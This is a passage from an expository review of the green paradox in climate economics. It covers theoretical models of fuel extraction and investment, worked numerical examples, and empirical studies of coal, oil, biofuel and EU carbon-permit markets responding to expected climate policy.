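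The result holds only if the government charges the tax from the start, since owners would otherwise hurry to sell before it began. In their review, van der Ploeg and Withagen give a similar warning about a carbon tax that starts low for political reasons and then rises quickly.

### Clean technology that sells today

In the models described so far, nobody buys clean energy until the day it replaces fossil fuel completely. Real wind and solar power already compete with fossil fuel, and they become more expensive to expand as the best sites fill up. Gerlagh's last model includes both features. In it, a cheaper substitute takes customers from fuel owners today as well as later, and neither a weak nor a strong paradox occurs, even though the stock of fuel is fixed.

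The same result holds in the two-period example. If clean energy takes 10 units of demand in each period, it affects sales just as a constant tax of 10 would. With a fixed stock, owners sell 58 units now instead of 60. If they choose their reserves, they sell 54 now and 36 later. Gerlagh's proof assumes that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. Van der Ploeg and Withagen note in their review that, with other demand curves, a subsidy for clean energy can still make owners exhaust their fuel faster.

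Clean technology also gets cheaper as companies make more of it. Hannesson (2018), in *The Green Paradox and learning by doing*, models a subsidised substitute whose cost falls faster the more companies produce. Extraction costs rise as the stock shrinks, so without the substitute, owners would abandon the last 10 of their 100 units of fuel. The substitute lowers the price of energy, so people use more early on, but it also supplies part of what they use. If a 1% price cut raises demand by 2%, extraction speeds up while it lasts, but owners abandon 60 units in one simulation instead of 10. If a 1% price cut raises demand by 1% or less, owners can extract less both each year and in total. Demand for energy usually responds weakly to price, so the second case seems more realistic.

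An expected tax can also speed up this learning. According to *The Green Paradox and Learning-by-Doing in the Renewable Energy Sector*, clean energy firms that expect high energy prices under a future carbon tax expand straight away to gain experience. If extraction costs rise gently enough, these firms can displace more fuel than owners bring forward, so that emissions fall even before the tax begins. In the example with the later tax of 20, this would happen if clean firms took more than 5 units of present demand, and the weak paradox would then disappear too.

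### Reserves that nobody has found yet

Owners can also leave fuel in the ground by exploring less. Van der Ploeg (2018), in *Breakthrough Renewables and the Green Paradox*, sets aside rising extraction costs and considers an initial outlay by owners as a separate reason why the paradox may fail. In an earlier model by van der Ploeg, a clean breakthrough may arrive at any time and make oil worthless. Owners pump faster while they wait but spend less on exploration, so the world burns less oil in total.

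In Österle's model, owners have to spend money to find fuel. A rising tax on their cash flow (what they receive minus what they spend) can slow warming, but the government has to commit to a high initial rate and keep the rate's growth within a certain range. That would be hard if Sinn is right that no parliament can bind the next.

Less exploration keeps fuel in the ground only if owners have not yet paid to find and develop it. If the tax of 20 came as a surprise after they had developed all 100 units, they would already have spent the money, and they would sell 68 units now and 32 later, as with a fixed stock. One announcement could therefore speed up sales from existing fields while stopping companies from opening new ones.

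### Sinn's reply

Sinn responded to these models in 2015 by defending his view that lower total emissions are not clearly better than later emissions. He argued that considering only the total requires giving up discounting. Without discounting, he said, the best rate of extraction would be zero even if fuel did no harm, because a finite stock spread over endless time leaves nothing for any one year.

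This is a fair objection to anyone who treats the total as the only goal, but Gerlagh, and van der Ploeg and Withagen, discount future damage and still find cases in which the discounted damage falls. It falls in the two-period example with an ordinary discount rate of 4% a year. Sinn's case for caring about timing is stronger if early warming could set off irreversible changes. Van der Ploeg and Withagen's review cites the economist Ralph Winter, who warned that a short burst of emissions might release methane from the ocean floor.

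Sinn also doubted that policy would reduce total extraction much. He granted that it would if extraction costs eventually rose above what buyers would pay, because any lasting fall in demand would then leave some fuel unsold. But whether costs rise that far depends on the technology and tastes of a distant future, so he thought nobody could rule out full exhaustion.

For oil and gas, the evidence on costs supports him. In *Coase, Hotelling and Pigou*, Heal and Schlenker (2019) used cost estimates for all the world's oil and gas fields. They estimated that a global carbon tax of $200 per ton of carbon dioxide, or about $86 per barrel of oil, would reduce cumulative emissions by only 4%. Most fields are so cheap to run that their owners would still sell everything at a much lower price.

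Gerlagh notes that coal is cheap partly because buyers and sellers know it is not scarce in the way that oil and gas are. A mine owner who earns little above cost may close the mine after a modest fall in price. Wind and solar power also compete more directly with coal than with oil, since power stations burn most of the world's coal. By Gerlagh's figures, coal contains more carbon than conventional oil and gas together, so total emissions depend more on coal than on cheap oil. In van der Ploeg and Withagen's simulations, a tax on coal did much better than a subsidy for renewables, for the climate and for overall welfare.

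## The case that expected policy cuts investment and output today

To sell more fuel, owners first have to drill wells or dig mines, and their customers need power stations and vehicles that burn it. The models described so far leave this out. This equipment often takes decades to pay for itself, so if investors expect climate policy to reduce its later earnings, they build less of it now. The world then extracts and burns less fuel even before the policy starts. This fall in investment, and then in output, is the investment effect, which economists also call disinvestment or divestment.

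### The example with capacity instead of a stock

Suppose fuel is plentiful in the two-period example, but owners need capacity to extract it. They can build capacity only at the start. Each unit costs 66.67 and produces one unit of fuel in each period at no further cost. As before, the price in each period is 100 minus the quantity sold, and interest between the periods is 50%.

Without a policy, owners build 60 units. Fuel then sells for 40 in both periods, and the later 40 is worth 26.67 today. Each unit of capacity therefore earns 66.67 in today's money, which is what it cost.

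Now suppose the government announces a tax of 20 on later sales before owners have built anything. If they still built 60 units, they would keep 40 on each sale now and only 20 later, or 53.33 in today's money, and would make a loss. They stop at the capacity *K* that just pays for itself:

(100 − *K*) + (100 − *K* − 20) / 1.5 = 66.67

The solution is 52. Fuel sells for 48 in both periods. Owners keep 48 now and 28 later, which together are worth 66.67 today.

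Present sales fall from 60 units to 52 because the tax makes equipment less valuable, and owners need that equipment to sell anything now. The present price rises from 40 to 48. When owners had a fixed stock, the same tax raised present sales to 68 and lowered the price to 32.

The tax has no such effect if it comes as a surprise after owners have built 60 units of capacity. They would still produce 60 units in each period, because running the equipment costs nothing, but they would lose 13.33 on each unit of capacity. If the later tax were above 40, they would also leave some capacity idle. Economists use the term "stranded assets" for assets that lose their value before they wear out.

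How much present output falls also depends on how long the equipment lasts. If half of the capacity wears out between the periods, and building costs are such that owners would still build 60 units without the tax, they would build about 54 with it. If all of the capacity wore out after the first period, a later tax would not affect present building.

### Why oil companies cannot simply pump faster

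Oil production resembles the capacity example more than the fixed stock in that a company can raise output only by drilling more wells. In *Hotelling under Pressure*, Anderson, Kellogg and Salant (2018) found that output from existing wells in Texas does not respond to the oil price, while drilling responds strongly. Underground pressure limits how fast oil can flow out of a well, and it falls as the oil comes out. Once a company has paid for a well, pumping costs little, so the company almost always pumps as much as the pressure allows.

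Anderson and colleagues therefore apply Hotelling's rule to drilling. The profit from a new well then has to grow at the rate of interest, where profit is the value of all the oil the well will produce minus the cost of the well.

Rising drilling costs also limit a rush. In the Texas data, a 10% rise in the oil price goes with about 7% more drilling and a nearly 8% higher daily cost of hiring a rig. If all owners tried to drill before a deadline, they would bid up the price of rigs and crews, and some would decide that hurrying was not worth it.

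To add this cost to the example with a fixed stock of 100 units, suppose the existing wells can lift at most 60 units in each period, the amount owners would sell now without a tax. After the government announces the later tax of 20, moving the first unit from later to now would bring in 40 instead of 26.67, a gain of 13.33. If the extra drilling costs more than that per unit, owners bring nothing forward. If it costs 5 per unit, they bring forward 5 units instead of the 8 they would without the drilling cost.

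Owners with spare capacity do not face this cost. Most oil companies have little, but Saudi Arabia and a few of its neighbours keep some wells below their limit so they can influence the price. These countries could respond to an expected policy within months.

### Weighing the two effects for oil

Kellogg built a model of the world oil market that contains both the green paradox and the investment effect. In its simplest version, companies drill up to the point where

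*c*(*D*) + *μ* = *θ*

Here *D* is the rate of drilling and *c* is the cost of one more well, which rises as companies drill faster. The scarcity rent of an undrilled site is *μ*. The value of a new well, *θ*, is the present value of all the oil it will produce:

*θ* = ∫ *P*(*t*) e^(−(*r* + *λ*)*t*) d*t*

*P* is the oil price, *r* is the interest rate and *λ* is the rate at which the well's output declines. If owners expect demand for oil to fall, *μ* falls because waiting is less attractive, which encourages drilling. But *θ* also falls because the new well will earn less, which discourages it. Drilling speeds up only if *μ* falls by more than *θ*.

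Where the scarcity rent is only a few dollars a barrel, it cannot fall by much, so the green paradox must be weak. Kellogg finds large rents in only one of four groups of producers:

| Producers | Interest rate they use | Yearly decline of a well | Scarcity rent per barrel | Output if they expect demand to fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates | 3% | 8% | $31 | Higher |
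| Other members of OPEC and its allies, such as Russia | 9% | 8% | Under $4 | Lower |
| Conventional oil elsewhere | 9% | 8% | Under $4 | Lower |
| Shale oil | 9% | 30% | Under $4 | Almost the same |

The last column compares what producers do when they foresee the fall in demand with what they do when it surprises them. Shale producers hardly react because their wells pay back quickly and they have little rent to lose. After five years, a shale well has produced more than four-fifths of its oil, but a conventional well only about a third.

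In Kellogg's main scenario, oil demand falls steadily from 2023 and reaches zero 75 years later. He simulates it once with producers who foresee the whole decline, and once with producers who expect, every six months, that demand will fall no further. Without any decline, the world would eventually extract 1,624 billion barrels. Surprised producers extract 1,244 billion and those with foresight extract 1,185 billion, so expecting the decline reduces the total by a further 4.8%. Producers with foresight already drill 2% less at the start, before demand has changed.

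The result varies with the assumptions:

| Change to the main scenario | Effect of foresight on total extraction |
|---|---|
| None | −4.8% |
| All wells decline as fast as shale wells | −1.4% |
| Investment pays off immediately | +2.3% |
| Reserves 60% larger | −7.9% |
| Reserves 21% smaller | +4.6% |
| All producers use an interest rate of 9% | −6.8% |
| All producers use an interest rate of 3% | +3.5% |
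| Investment pays off immediately and all use 3% | +11.0% |
| Demand disappears in 50 years | −8.5% |
| Demand disappears in 100 years | +0.1% |

Kellogg concludes that a green paradox is unlikely to be a significant problem, because a large one requires both very short-lived investments and interest rates close to those on US government debt. The argument against a large green paradox is convincing, but the direction of the effect is less certain. With ordinary wells and reserves a fifth smaller, foresight raises extraction by almost as much as it lowers it in the main scenario. But the smaller reserve estimate excludes undiscovered oil, and official agencies publish estimates well above even the main one, so larger reserves seem more likely than smaller ones. In most rows, the effect of foresight is also small compared with the 27% of oil that stays in the ground in the main scenario.

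The model leaves out exploration and large offshore platforms, which take years to produce anything, and including them should make the investment effect stronger. It also fixes the stock of oil sites, which probably exaggerates the green paradox. On the other hand, it assumes producers always pump at full capacity, so in the model Saudi Arabia and its neighbours have no idle wells they could use to sell more oil quickly.

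In the model, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates restrict their output to keep the price up, but this changes the effect of foresight only slightly. If they competed like other producers throughout, foresight would reduce total extraction by 5.2% instead of 4.8%. The difference is larger if the expected fall in demand makes them stop cooperating. Members of a cartel hold back oil today partly to protect the profits they can earn together later, and they have less reason to do so if those profits are going to disappear. If their cooperation collapses as soon as they foresee the decline, total extraction is still 2.3% lower than if the decline came as a surprise. But producers extract more of the oil early, so extraction discounted at 3% a year is 0.7% higher.

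### Power stations and stranded assets

Expected policy can also reduce investment by the people who buy fuel. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Baldwin, Cai and Kuralbayeva, 2019) models investors deciding when to stop building fossil-fuel power stations, using coal plants as the basis. Investors can't recover the money they put into a coal plant or convert the plant into a wind farm, so an investor who expects coal power to become unprofitable stops building some time before it does.

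As old plants wear out and nobody replaces them, the remaining ones earn more than investments elsewhere. These extra profits compensate their owners for later losses. Stagecoach companies similarly stopped investing in horses and equipment when railways spread in the first half of the nineteenth century. Coach fares rose, and more passengers switched to trains.

Baldwin and colleagues derive a minimum for the number of years, *N*, between the end of building and the start of low returns:

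*N* ≥ [ln(*d*₁ + *d*₂) − ln *d*₁] / [ln(1 + *e*) − ln(1 − *δ*)]

Here *e* is the yearly return on other investments and *δ* is the share of the asset that wears out each year. In the good years the asset's return can exceed *e* by at most *d*₁, and in the bad years it falls short of *e* by at least *d*₂. If *e* and *δ* are both 10% and *d*₁ equals *d*₂, investors stop building at least four years early. For a very durable asset, such as the layout of a city, *δ* might be 1%. If *e* is 4% and *d*₁ is a third of *d*₂, investors stop at least 29 years early.

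The same paper includes a simulation of the world economy that starts in 2012. Under the best policy that limits warming to about 2°C, investors stop building coal plants around 2020. If they could convert old plants into other equipment, they would keep building until 2027. The existing plants run at full capacity until about 2045, and after that some stand idle. Investors foresee this but still build plants before 2020 because the early profits are high enough. If policy is mild, it makes hardly any difference whether owners can convert their plants.

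Companies have continued to build coal plants since 2020, especially in China. This does not refute the model, which assumes that everybody expects a strict policy. It suggests that many investors have not expected one, or that their governments have protected them from its consequences.

This model contains only one fossil fuel, so it cannot show whether investors' caution outweighs a rush by oil owners. Nico Bauer, Christophe McGlade and two colleagues compared these effects in more detailed energy models, simulating carbon prices that start at various dates and reach between $25 and $300 per ton of carbon dioxide by 2050. *Coal phase-out* (2018), from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, reports that investors in these simulations begin to leave coal power about ten years before the price takes effect, and that emissions before it starts are 5% to 20% lower than they would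 otherwise be.

Coal accounts for most of this fall, because a carbon price of only $20 per ton doubles the cost of using it. Oil is much less sensitive to a carbon price. Some owners of large oil reserves increase production, but too little to offset the reduction from coal. Expected policy raises emissions only if carbon pricing starts very late (for example, after 2050) and at a very low level.

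These results assume that investors plan well and believe what governments announce, and that the carbon price is the same everywhere. Sinn doubted that governments can commit to a policy, but he also expected later governments to be stricter than current law. Builders of coal plants have as much reason to fear this as owners of oil fields, so Sinn's political argument supports the investment effect as well as the green paradox.

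### How the length of the lead time matters

The two effects may be strongest at different times. *The calm before the storm*, a talk by Bauer, Hilaire and Bertram (2014) on earlier simulations, reported that cuts in investment matter mainly shortly before a carbon tax begins. Fuel owners' efforts to sell sooner matter only if they have about 5 to 15 years' notice. A likely reason is that a power station built two years before the tax will pay it for almost its whole life, while one built fifteen years before will have earned back much of its cost by the time the tax begins. Fuel owners need several years to bring much more fuel to market.

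Announcing the tax changed emissions by less than 50 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in total. That is less than 5% of the amount the world could still emit with a two-in-three chance of staying below 2°C, which Bauer and colleagues put at up to 1,100 billion tonnes.

In Kellogg's main scenario, demand starts falling immediately, so producers have no lead time. He also simulates a decline that starts five years later, which is closer to an announced policy. By then, a conventional well drilled at the start has lost a third of its flow, so the fall in demand reduces its value by less than an immediate fall would. Companies drill more at first, extraction rises and the oil price falls, which is a weak green paradox. As the decline approaches, they cut back, and they end up extracting 3.5% less than they would if the decline came as a surprise.

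Even this early rush disappears if Saudi Arabia and its neighbours use the same 9% interest rate as the other producers. Extraction is lower from the beginning, and at the start of the fifth year oil costs $84.50 a barrel instead of $83.18. Oil and gas executives seem to expect something similar. In a 2023 survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, which Kellogg cites, most thought a move away from fossil fuels would raise the oil price over the next five years.

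If these models are right, a long lead time can produce a burst of activity soon after the announcement and a lull, rather than a rush, just before the policy starts. But the models assume that the policy applies equally to old and new equipment. A rule that exempted equipment built by a certain date would give companies a reason to build more before then.

Phasing in a restriction slowly also has advantages that studies of the green paradox tend to leave out. *Climate Policy and the Energy Transition* (Sarkis 2026) models an economy that can stop using fossil energy quickly but needs years to build clean capacity. Tightening an emissions limit gradually instead of all at once improves welfare by 2.26 percentage points if the limit covers firms and households, and by 5.06 points if it covers only firms. Fuel companies in the model respond to climate policy by extracting and exploring less,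 and their reserves lose value, so fuel in the ground can also become a stranded asset. A government that shortened the lead time to prevent a rush to extract would have to weigh any gain against the cost of closing old equipment before its replacement was ready.

### When nobody knows the date

The cases so far assume that owners know exactly when demand will fall. In *A Run on Fossil Fuel?* (Barnett, 2024), the change comes at an unknown time and becomes more likely as the world warms. If people expect a clean technology to displace fossil fuels, companies produce more now and the price falls (a "run"). If they expect a tax that makes emissions much more expensive, companies produce less and the price rises (a "reverse run").

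Barnett attributes the difference to each change's effect on the economy. A clean breakthrough benefits the whole economy, so there is no reason to delay it, and any fuel still in the ground will lose value when the breakthrough comes. A costly tax is worth postponing, and burning less fuel helps do so by slowing warming, which makes the tax less likely. Output falls here because burning less delays the tax, whereas in the capacity example it falls because a new well or power station might lose value.

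Competing companies probably would not behave this way. One company's fuel has almost no effect on the climate, so holding it back would hardly delay the tax, and the company would bear the whole cost of waiting. A government that owned much of the world's oil might hold fuel back, and so might companies that already had to pay for the damage their fuel causes.

Companies lose value in both of Barnett's cases, so a fall in their share prices after climate news cannot show which one applies. Barnett therefore also looked at oil output and prices, and estimated that output rises and the price falls when a move away from fossil fuels becomes more likely. The effect was statistically significant only between 2009 and 2019. If buyers giving up oil-burning cars and boilers had caused the lower price, output should have fallen too. Higher output at a lower price suggests that producers were speeding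 up production, as they do at first in Kellogg's scenario with a five-year delay. But the estimates cover only oil, and the investment effect should be strongest for coal.

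## What fossil fuel markets did when climate policy was expected

Economists who look for a green paradox in real markets usually start with prices, which exchanges record daily and which should fall if fuel owners try to sell sooner. But a lower price raises emissions only if buyers burn more fuel in response, and extra emissions today raise total damage only if later cuts are too small to offset them. Studies have found several price changes in the direction Sinn's argument predicts, but much less evidence that anybody burned more fuel. Their conclusions about total damage come mostly from models.

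### Why the effect is hard to measure

Owners respond to the policy they expect, and nobody records what they expect. Traders usually expect a law before it passes. In the two-period example, announcing a later tax of 20 lowers the present price from 40 to 32. If owners already gave the tax a 50% chance, the price would be 36 the day before the vote, and the vote would lower it by only 4. If they were certain of the tax, the vote would not change the price, and a researcher who compared prices before and after it would wrongly conclude that the policy had no effect.

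Fuel prices can also affect whether a climate bill passes. Norman and Schlenker (2024), in *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, point out that a bill may pass more easily when the fuel it restricts is already losing value, because the fuel's owners have less to defend. A looming recession could also lower the oil price and change a bill's chances at the same time.

Daily swings in the oil price also make the effect hard to detect. A war scare or an OPEC meeting can easily move the price by 2% in a day. Norman and Schlenker's main estimate is that a rise of 10 percentage points in the odds of an American climate law lowered the price by about 0.3%, or some 25 cents on a $75 barrel. Researchers need either many pieces of news or one large surprise to detect an effect that small.

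### Coal before the Acid Rain Program

The earliest test involves a policy to limit sulphur dioxide rather than carbon emissions. In the summer of 1989, President George H. W. Bush's administration proposed the Acid Rain Program, a cap with tradable permits on sulphur dioxide from American power stations. Bush signed it into law in November 1990, and it took effect in January 1995 for 263 high-emission generating units. Mine owners therefore had more than four years' notice that coal, especially high-sulphur coal, would become harder to sell.

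In *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?*, Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2012) used monthly records of coal deliveries to about 400 power stations between 1986 and 1994. If mine owners had hurried to sell before the restrictions took effect, coal prices should have fallen, and power stations should have burned more coal and switched to dirtier coal, whose owners had the most to lose.

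Coal did become cheaper on the spot market, where power stations buy for immediate delivery instead of under long contracts. After adjusting for quality, origin and transport costs, the average price in 1990–1992 was 9% lower than in the three years before. The discount for high-sulphur coal also grew by about 40%.

This price comparison is the weaker half of the study because it has no control group. Every power station bought in the same falling market, so anything else that changed around 1990, such as the recession that began that year, could have contributed. The result also depends heavily on 1988, when coal was unusually expensive. Without that year, the fall shrinks from about 14 cents per unit of heat to between 8 and 9. Prices rose again in 1993 and 1994, when owners should have been most anxious to sell. Di Maria and colleagues suggest that a seven-month miners' strike in 1993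 caused this rise.

The study had a proper comparison group for coal quantities, because some power stations in the same states already had to meet federal sulphur limits and so had little freedom to take advantage of cheap coal. The stations that the new cap would cover first had been almost free of federal rules and could have burned more before 1995, but on average they showed no clear increase. In 1992, for example, they bought an estimated 3% more coal, measured by heat content, than the comparison group would suggest, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way. This rules out a large increase, but not one of several per cent.

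By contrast, stations that bought more than 40% of their coal on the spot market increased their purchases by about 13% relative to the other stations facing the new cap, and by roughly 8% relative to the comparison group. Some stations may have passed the 40% mark only because they needed extra coal for another reason and bought it on the spot market. Di Maria and colleagues got similar results when they classified stations by their purchases over the whole period, which makes this explanation less likely.

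The affected stations did not switch to dirtier coal. Their coal was dirtier on average than the comparison group's, but from 1991 the gap narrowed on the spot market, and by 1993 it was narrowing across all their deliveries. It narrowed most in states whose regulators had to approve a plan for meeting the cap in advance. Managers seem to have used the lead time to try new fuels and renegotiate contracts. This preparation lowered emissions before the cap applied, though it plays little part in any of the main theories of the green paradox.

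Di Maria and colleagues therefore find no substantive evidence that the announcement raised emissions. They caution that this result may not fully carry over to climate policy, because the power stations they studied had little room to burn more coal. Long contracts covered at least four-fifths of coal deals, many of the stations already ran near full capacity, and nobody would enlarge an old station to exploit four years of cheap coal. If rich countries announced a carbon cap, growing economies outside it would have more freedom to burn the fuel.

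### Coal on the weekend the Senate bill collapsed

In June 2009 the US House of Representatives passed the Waxman-Markey bill by 219 votes to 212. The bill would have capped most American greenhouse gas emissions and cut them to 17% below their 2005 level by 2020 and 83% below by 2050. The Senate spent the following year on a similar bill, which needed 60 votes and so the support of at least one Republican. Lindsey Graham was that Republican until Saturday 24 April 2010, when he withdrew his support two days before he and two colleagues were due to present the finished bill.

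This event was useful for research because it surprised even the bill's other sponsors and happened while the markets were closed. In *Green Expectations*, Lemoine (2013) compared Friday's and Monday's prices for futures, which are contracts that set a price now for delivery in a later month. The bill would have started to price carbon in 2013, and every coal contract he used expired before then, so the bill could affect these prices only through expectations. If the threat of a carbon price had been lowering coal prices, removing it should have raised them.

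On Monday the nearest coal contracts rose by about 2%, or $1.30 a ton, with a 90% confidence interval from $0.10 to $2.50. Contracts for delivery late in 2011 rose by about 1%. Natural gas prices hardly moved. A carbon price would have hurt gas less than coal and might have helped it.

With only one event to study, Lemoine cannot average across events, and the usual statistical tests can mislead. His more cautious test measures how often coal prices rose as much on ordinary days. For the nearest contracts, they did so on roughly 3 or 4 days in 100, so the rise was unusual but could plausibly be a coincidence. The trade press attributed Monday's rise to strong demand from German power companies. Lemoine answers that such news should also have moved shipping rates or other commodities, which he controlled for.

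Norman and Schlenker raise two further doubts. The Deepwater Horizon oil spill was unfolding in the same week, and it is unclear when traders learned the bill was in trouble, since Senate leaders had moved immigration reform ahead of it on the Thursday. Coal prices had already risen by nearly 2% on the Friday. If that rise reflected the same news leaking out, Lemoine's estimate captures only about half of the effect.

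The rise in coal prices is also puzzlingly large. A betting market put the chance of a cap-and-trade law by the end of 2010 at about 30% before the Friday and 22% at the close on Monday. Coal rose by nearly 4% over those two trading days. If the 8-point fall in the odds caused the whole rise, certain passage of the bill would have cut the price of coal by almost half, which is hard to believe for a fuel with little scarcity rent. Lemoine warns that so few people traded these bets that the odds may not reflect what coal traders expected. Part of the rise may also have been due to chance.

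In the published version of *Green Expectations*, Lemoine (2017) concludes that storage seems to have driven the response. A company that expects a carbon price in three years has less reason to keep a large stockpile of coal. Once the bill collapsed, stored coal became more valuable and companies wanted to hold more of it, which raised the price. This differs from Sinn's mechanism, in which mine owners empty their deposits, and it probably limits the effect, because stockpiles hold much less coal than mines.

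Lemoine estimates that the debate about the bill may have added over 12 million tons of carbon dioxide by April 2010. The United States emitted more than that every day. He inferred the extra emissions from the change in price rather than observing them.

### Oil and the odds of a climate law

Norman and Schlenker used the betting market for the whole period from May 2009 to December 2010 rather than relying on one weekend. The market's odds of a cap-and-trade law ranged from 0 to 57% and peaked when the House passed Waxman-Markey. For each of 420 trading days, they compared the change in the odds with the change in the price of oil for delivery 1 to 24 months later, adjusting for stock market movements. The table shows how much each price or stock would change if the odds went from 0 to 100%. The 95% ranges are calculated from the standard errors they report.

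| | Estimated change | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Oil price, all days | −3.4% | −7.1% to +0.2% |
| Oil price, only the 26 days when the odds moved by 5 points or more | −7.1% | −11.8% to −2.4% |
| The same 26 days, with stock market effects estimated from all days | −4.0% | −8.3% to +0.2% |
| Copper price | −1.6% | −6.2% to +3.0% |
| Aluminium price | +1.3% | −3.0% to +5.6% |
| Steel price | −0.7% | −2.8% to +1.5% |
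| Oil in storage (weekly) | −4.8% | −9.7% to +0.2% |

The oil price fell when a climate law became more likely and rose when it became less likely. On most of the 26 days with large moves, the news was about politicians backing or opposing the bill, often around meetings scheduled well in advance. That day's oil price is unlikely to have caused this news. Consistent with this, the oil price showed no significant link to the next day's odds that the law would pass.

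The fall in storage helps to distinguish the green paradox from a fear that the law would hurt the economy. If that fear had led buyers to want less oil, the price would have fallen and unsold oil would have piled up. Stocks fell along with the price, which suggests that owners were releasing oil. The price of oil for delivery in two years also fell at least as much as the price for delivery the next month. A temporary disturbance, such as a cold winter, usually affects prices for the nearest months most, whereas a future cap should lower prices for all delivery dates.

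The metals are a limited check on the oil result. A law that hurt growth should have lowered the copper price too. Copper showed no significant response, but its uncertainty range is so wide that it easily includes the oil estimate. The main oil estimate just misses significance at the 5% level, and the largest figure in the table depends on 26 days and on how the researchers adjust for the stock market.

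The coal results are a problem for both studies. When Norman and Schlenker ran the same test on coal futures, they estimated that certainty that the law would pass lowered the price by only 1%, which was not significant. On the days with the largest moves, the estimate was 5.5%, still far below what Lemoine's weekend implies at face value. Norman and Schlenker suggest that American air quality rules already restricted coal so tightly that a carbon cap would have made little difference to it.

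Their other evidence adds less. Oil futures fell by 0.5% to 0.9% more than expected on the day in June 2015 when a Dutch court ordered the government to cut emissions faster. They also fell by about 0.5% in December 2006, when newspapers reported that a decisive US Supreme Court judge seemed to favour states that wanted carbon dioxide from cars regulated. Oil often moves by more than 1% in a day for no known reason. Norman and Schlenker count both falls as statistically significant, but each happened on a single day, so Lemoine's objection to the usual tests applies.

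In monthly data from 1981 to 2019, oil also tended to be cheaper when American newspapers wrote more about international climate negotiations. Coverage peaked during the Copenhagen conference of 2009 and the Paris conference of 2015. During the Paris conference, OPEC failed to agree on an output limit, which lowered the oil price for reasons unrelated to the climate. Coverage of renewable energy policy had no significant link with the oil price.

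### From a lower price to more fuel burned

Norman and Schlenker calculate that passing the law would have raised world oil consumption by 2% in that year. They did not observe this in consumption data, but multiplied the 3.4% price fall by an estimate that demand rises 0.6% for every 1% fall in price. That estimate describes buyers who have had years to choose different cars and homes. Elsewhere in the paper they use 0.26% for the short run, which would give a rise of about 0.9%. An earlier version gave a range of 2% to 4%, which also shows how much the result depends on the method.

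Since the law never passed, the effect of the debate is the more relevant figure. By their estimate, the debate added about one day's worth of world oil consumption over twenty months, though this calculation uses the short-run response.

Some evidence suggests that companies did more than cut prices. Norman and Schlenker cite a 2018 study by Ryan Merrill, which found that American oil and gas firms sped up investment in wells when climate bills came out of committee in Congress. This is the opposite of the investment effect and fits better with the early burst of drilling in Kellogg's scenario with a five-year delay, and with Barnett's finding that oil output rose when a move away from fossil fuels became more likely.

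This evidence cannot show how much oil the world will eventually burn. Actively traded oil futures cover only two years, and a price fall over that period is compatible with either more or less extraction over a century, so Norman and Schlenker see no conflict between their results and Kellogg's. They note, however, that his finding of oil left in the ground depends on demand falling almost to zero. If 15% of demand survives, for uses such as aircraft and chemicals, his model predicts that owners will extract nearly all the oil.

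Lemoine used natural gas prices and a model to argue that the Senate bill would have reduced total emissions if it had passed, despite the extra coal burned beforehand. This is plausible because a 17% cut from the 2005 level is more than a billion tonnes a year, while the debate added 12 million tons. But the bill did not pass, so no later cuts offset the extra emissions. Governments discuss far more climate laws than they pass, and a study that counts only the enacted ones would leave out the emissions caused by failed bills.

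Schneider, in *Climate policy, resource owners' anticipations and the green paradox*, reviews the conflicting evidence and argues that resource owners do anticipate climate policy, but that researchers tend to overestimate how much this affects the climate. That seems right for quantities. The evidence for an effect on oil prices is reasonably good, but the largest measured rise in purchases was among power stations that relied on the spot market. These were a minority of buyers, and the same study found no rise overall.

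### Subsidies for a substitute

Sinn's argument also applies when owners expect competition from a cleaner fuel. The United States has subsidised biofuels, mainly ethanol from maize, for decades. Grafton, Kompas and colleagues (*US biofuels subsidies and CO2 emissions*, 2014) used American energy data from 1981 to 2011 and found that the subsidies and the growth of biofuel production led fossil fuel producers to extract faster, a weak green paradox.

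Whether emissions rose on balance depends on how clean the biofuel is. Replacing petrol with ethanol saves some carbon dioxide, but growing the maize and distilling the alcohol also burn fuel, and faster oil extraction cancels part of the saving. Grafton and colleagues estimate that the subsidies probably raised emissions if ethanol directly saves less than 26% of the emissions from the petrol it replaces, or less than 57% once long-run effects count. American law requires ethanol from new plants to save at least 20%, so fuel that just meets the standard would probably raise emissions by either estimate.

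These thresholds deserve some caution, partly because they rest on only about thirty annual observations. Norman and Schlenker point out that the study uses biofuel production as a proxy for subsidies, and that governments may find it easier to support biofuels when demand for all fuel is strong. Strong demand would also encourage drilling, so biofuel production and drilling would rise together even if neither caused the other. The test also measures the response to biofuels already on sale, so it cannot isolate how owners responded to the prospect of more competition later.

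Grafton told Canary Media that the effect was "not large in the grand scheme of things". But the broader point about prices seems sound. Allaire and Brown (2015) note in *The Green Paradox of U.S. Biofuel Subsidies* that regulators typically count the fuel that ethanol replaces but ignore the lower fuel prices that encourage people to burn more.

### The European carbon market

In the tests so far, owners change what they do with their fuel when they expect climate policy. The European Union's carbon market raises a related problem with permits. Power stations, factories and airlines in the market must hand in one permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and they can save unused permits for later years. If the number of permits is fixed, announcing a future cut in demand for them could change when companies emit but not how much they emit in total.

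Since 2019 the total number of permits has not been fixed. Companies had saved so many that the price stayed very low, so the EU created the market stability reserve. Under the original rules, if companies held more than 833 million unused permits, the EU withheld permits equal to 24% of their savings from its auctions each year and put them in the reserve. From 2023 it also cancelled permits in the reserve above a certain level, so when companies save more permits, the total they can ever use falls.

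Gerlagh, Heijmans and Rosendahl (2021) argue in *An Endogenous Emissions Cap Produces a Green Paradox* that, under this rule, announcing a future cut in demand can raise total emissions. Suppose companies hold 1,500 million unused permits when several governments announce that they will close their coal plants in fifteen years. The closures will leave more permits for everybody else, so companies expect permits to be cheap later. They have less reason to save them, and today's price falls. If companies respond by emitting 100 million tonnes more now, their savings fall to 1,400 million permits.

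The reserve then takes in 336 million permits instead of 360 million. The other 24 million go to auction, so the gap in savings narrows from 100 million to 76 million. The next year the reserve takes in about 18 million fewer, and after five years it has taken in about 75 million fewer in all. If the EU would have cancelled those permits, companies can now use them, and total emissions rise by about 75 million tonnes.

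The closures need not make up for this. By the time they happen, companies may have used up most of their saved permits, and the reserve will have stopped taking in permits. Other companies then use the permits that the coal plants no longer need. If the governments closed the plants today, the spare permits would add to those already saved, the reserve would take in more and total emissions would fall. The same closures can therefore raise or lower total emissions depending on how far ahead governments announce them.

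This result is worse than Sinn's, because companies emit more in total as well as sooner. It comes from a model and concerns the rules of one market. The example assumes that companies look fifteen years ahead and believe the announcement. If they plan only a few years ahead, distant closures will barely affect how many permits they save.

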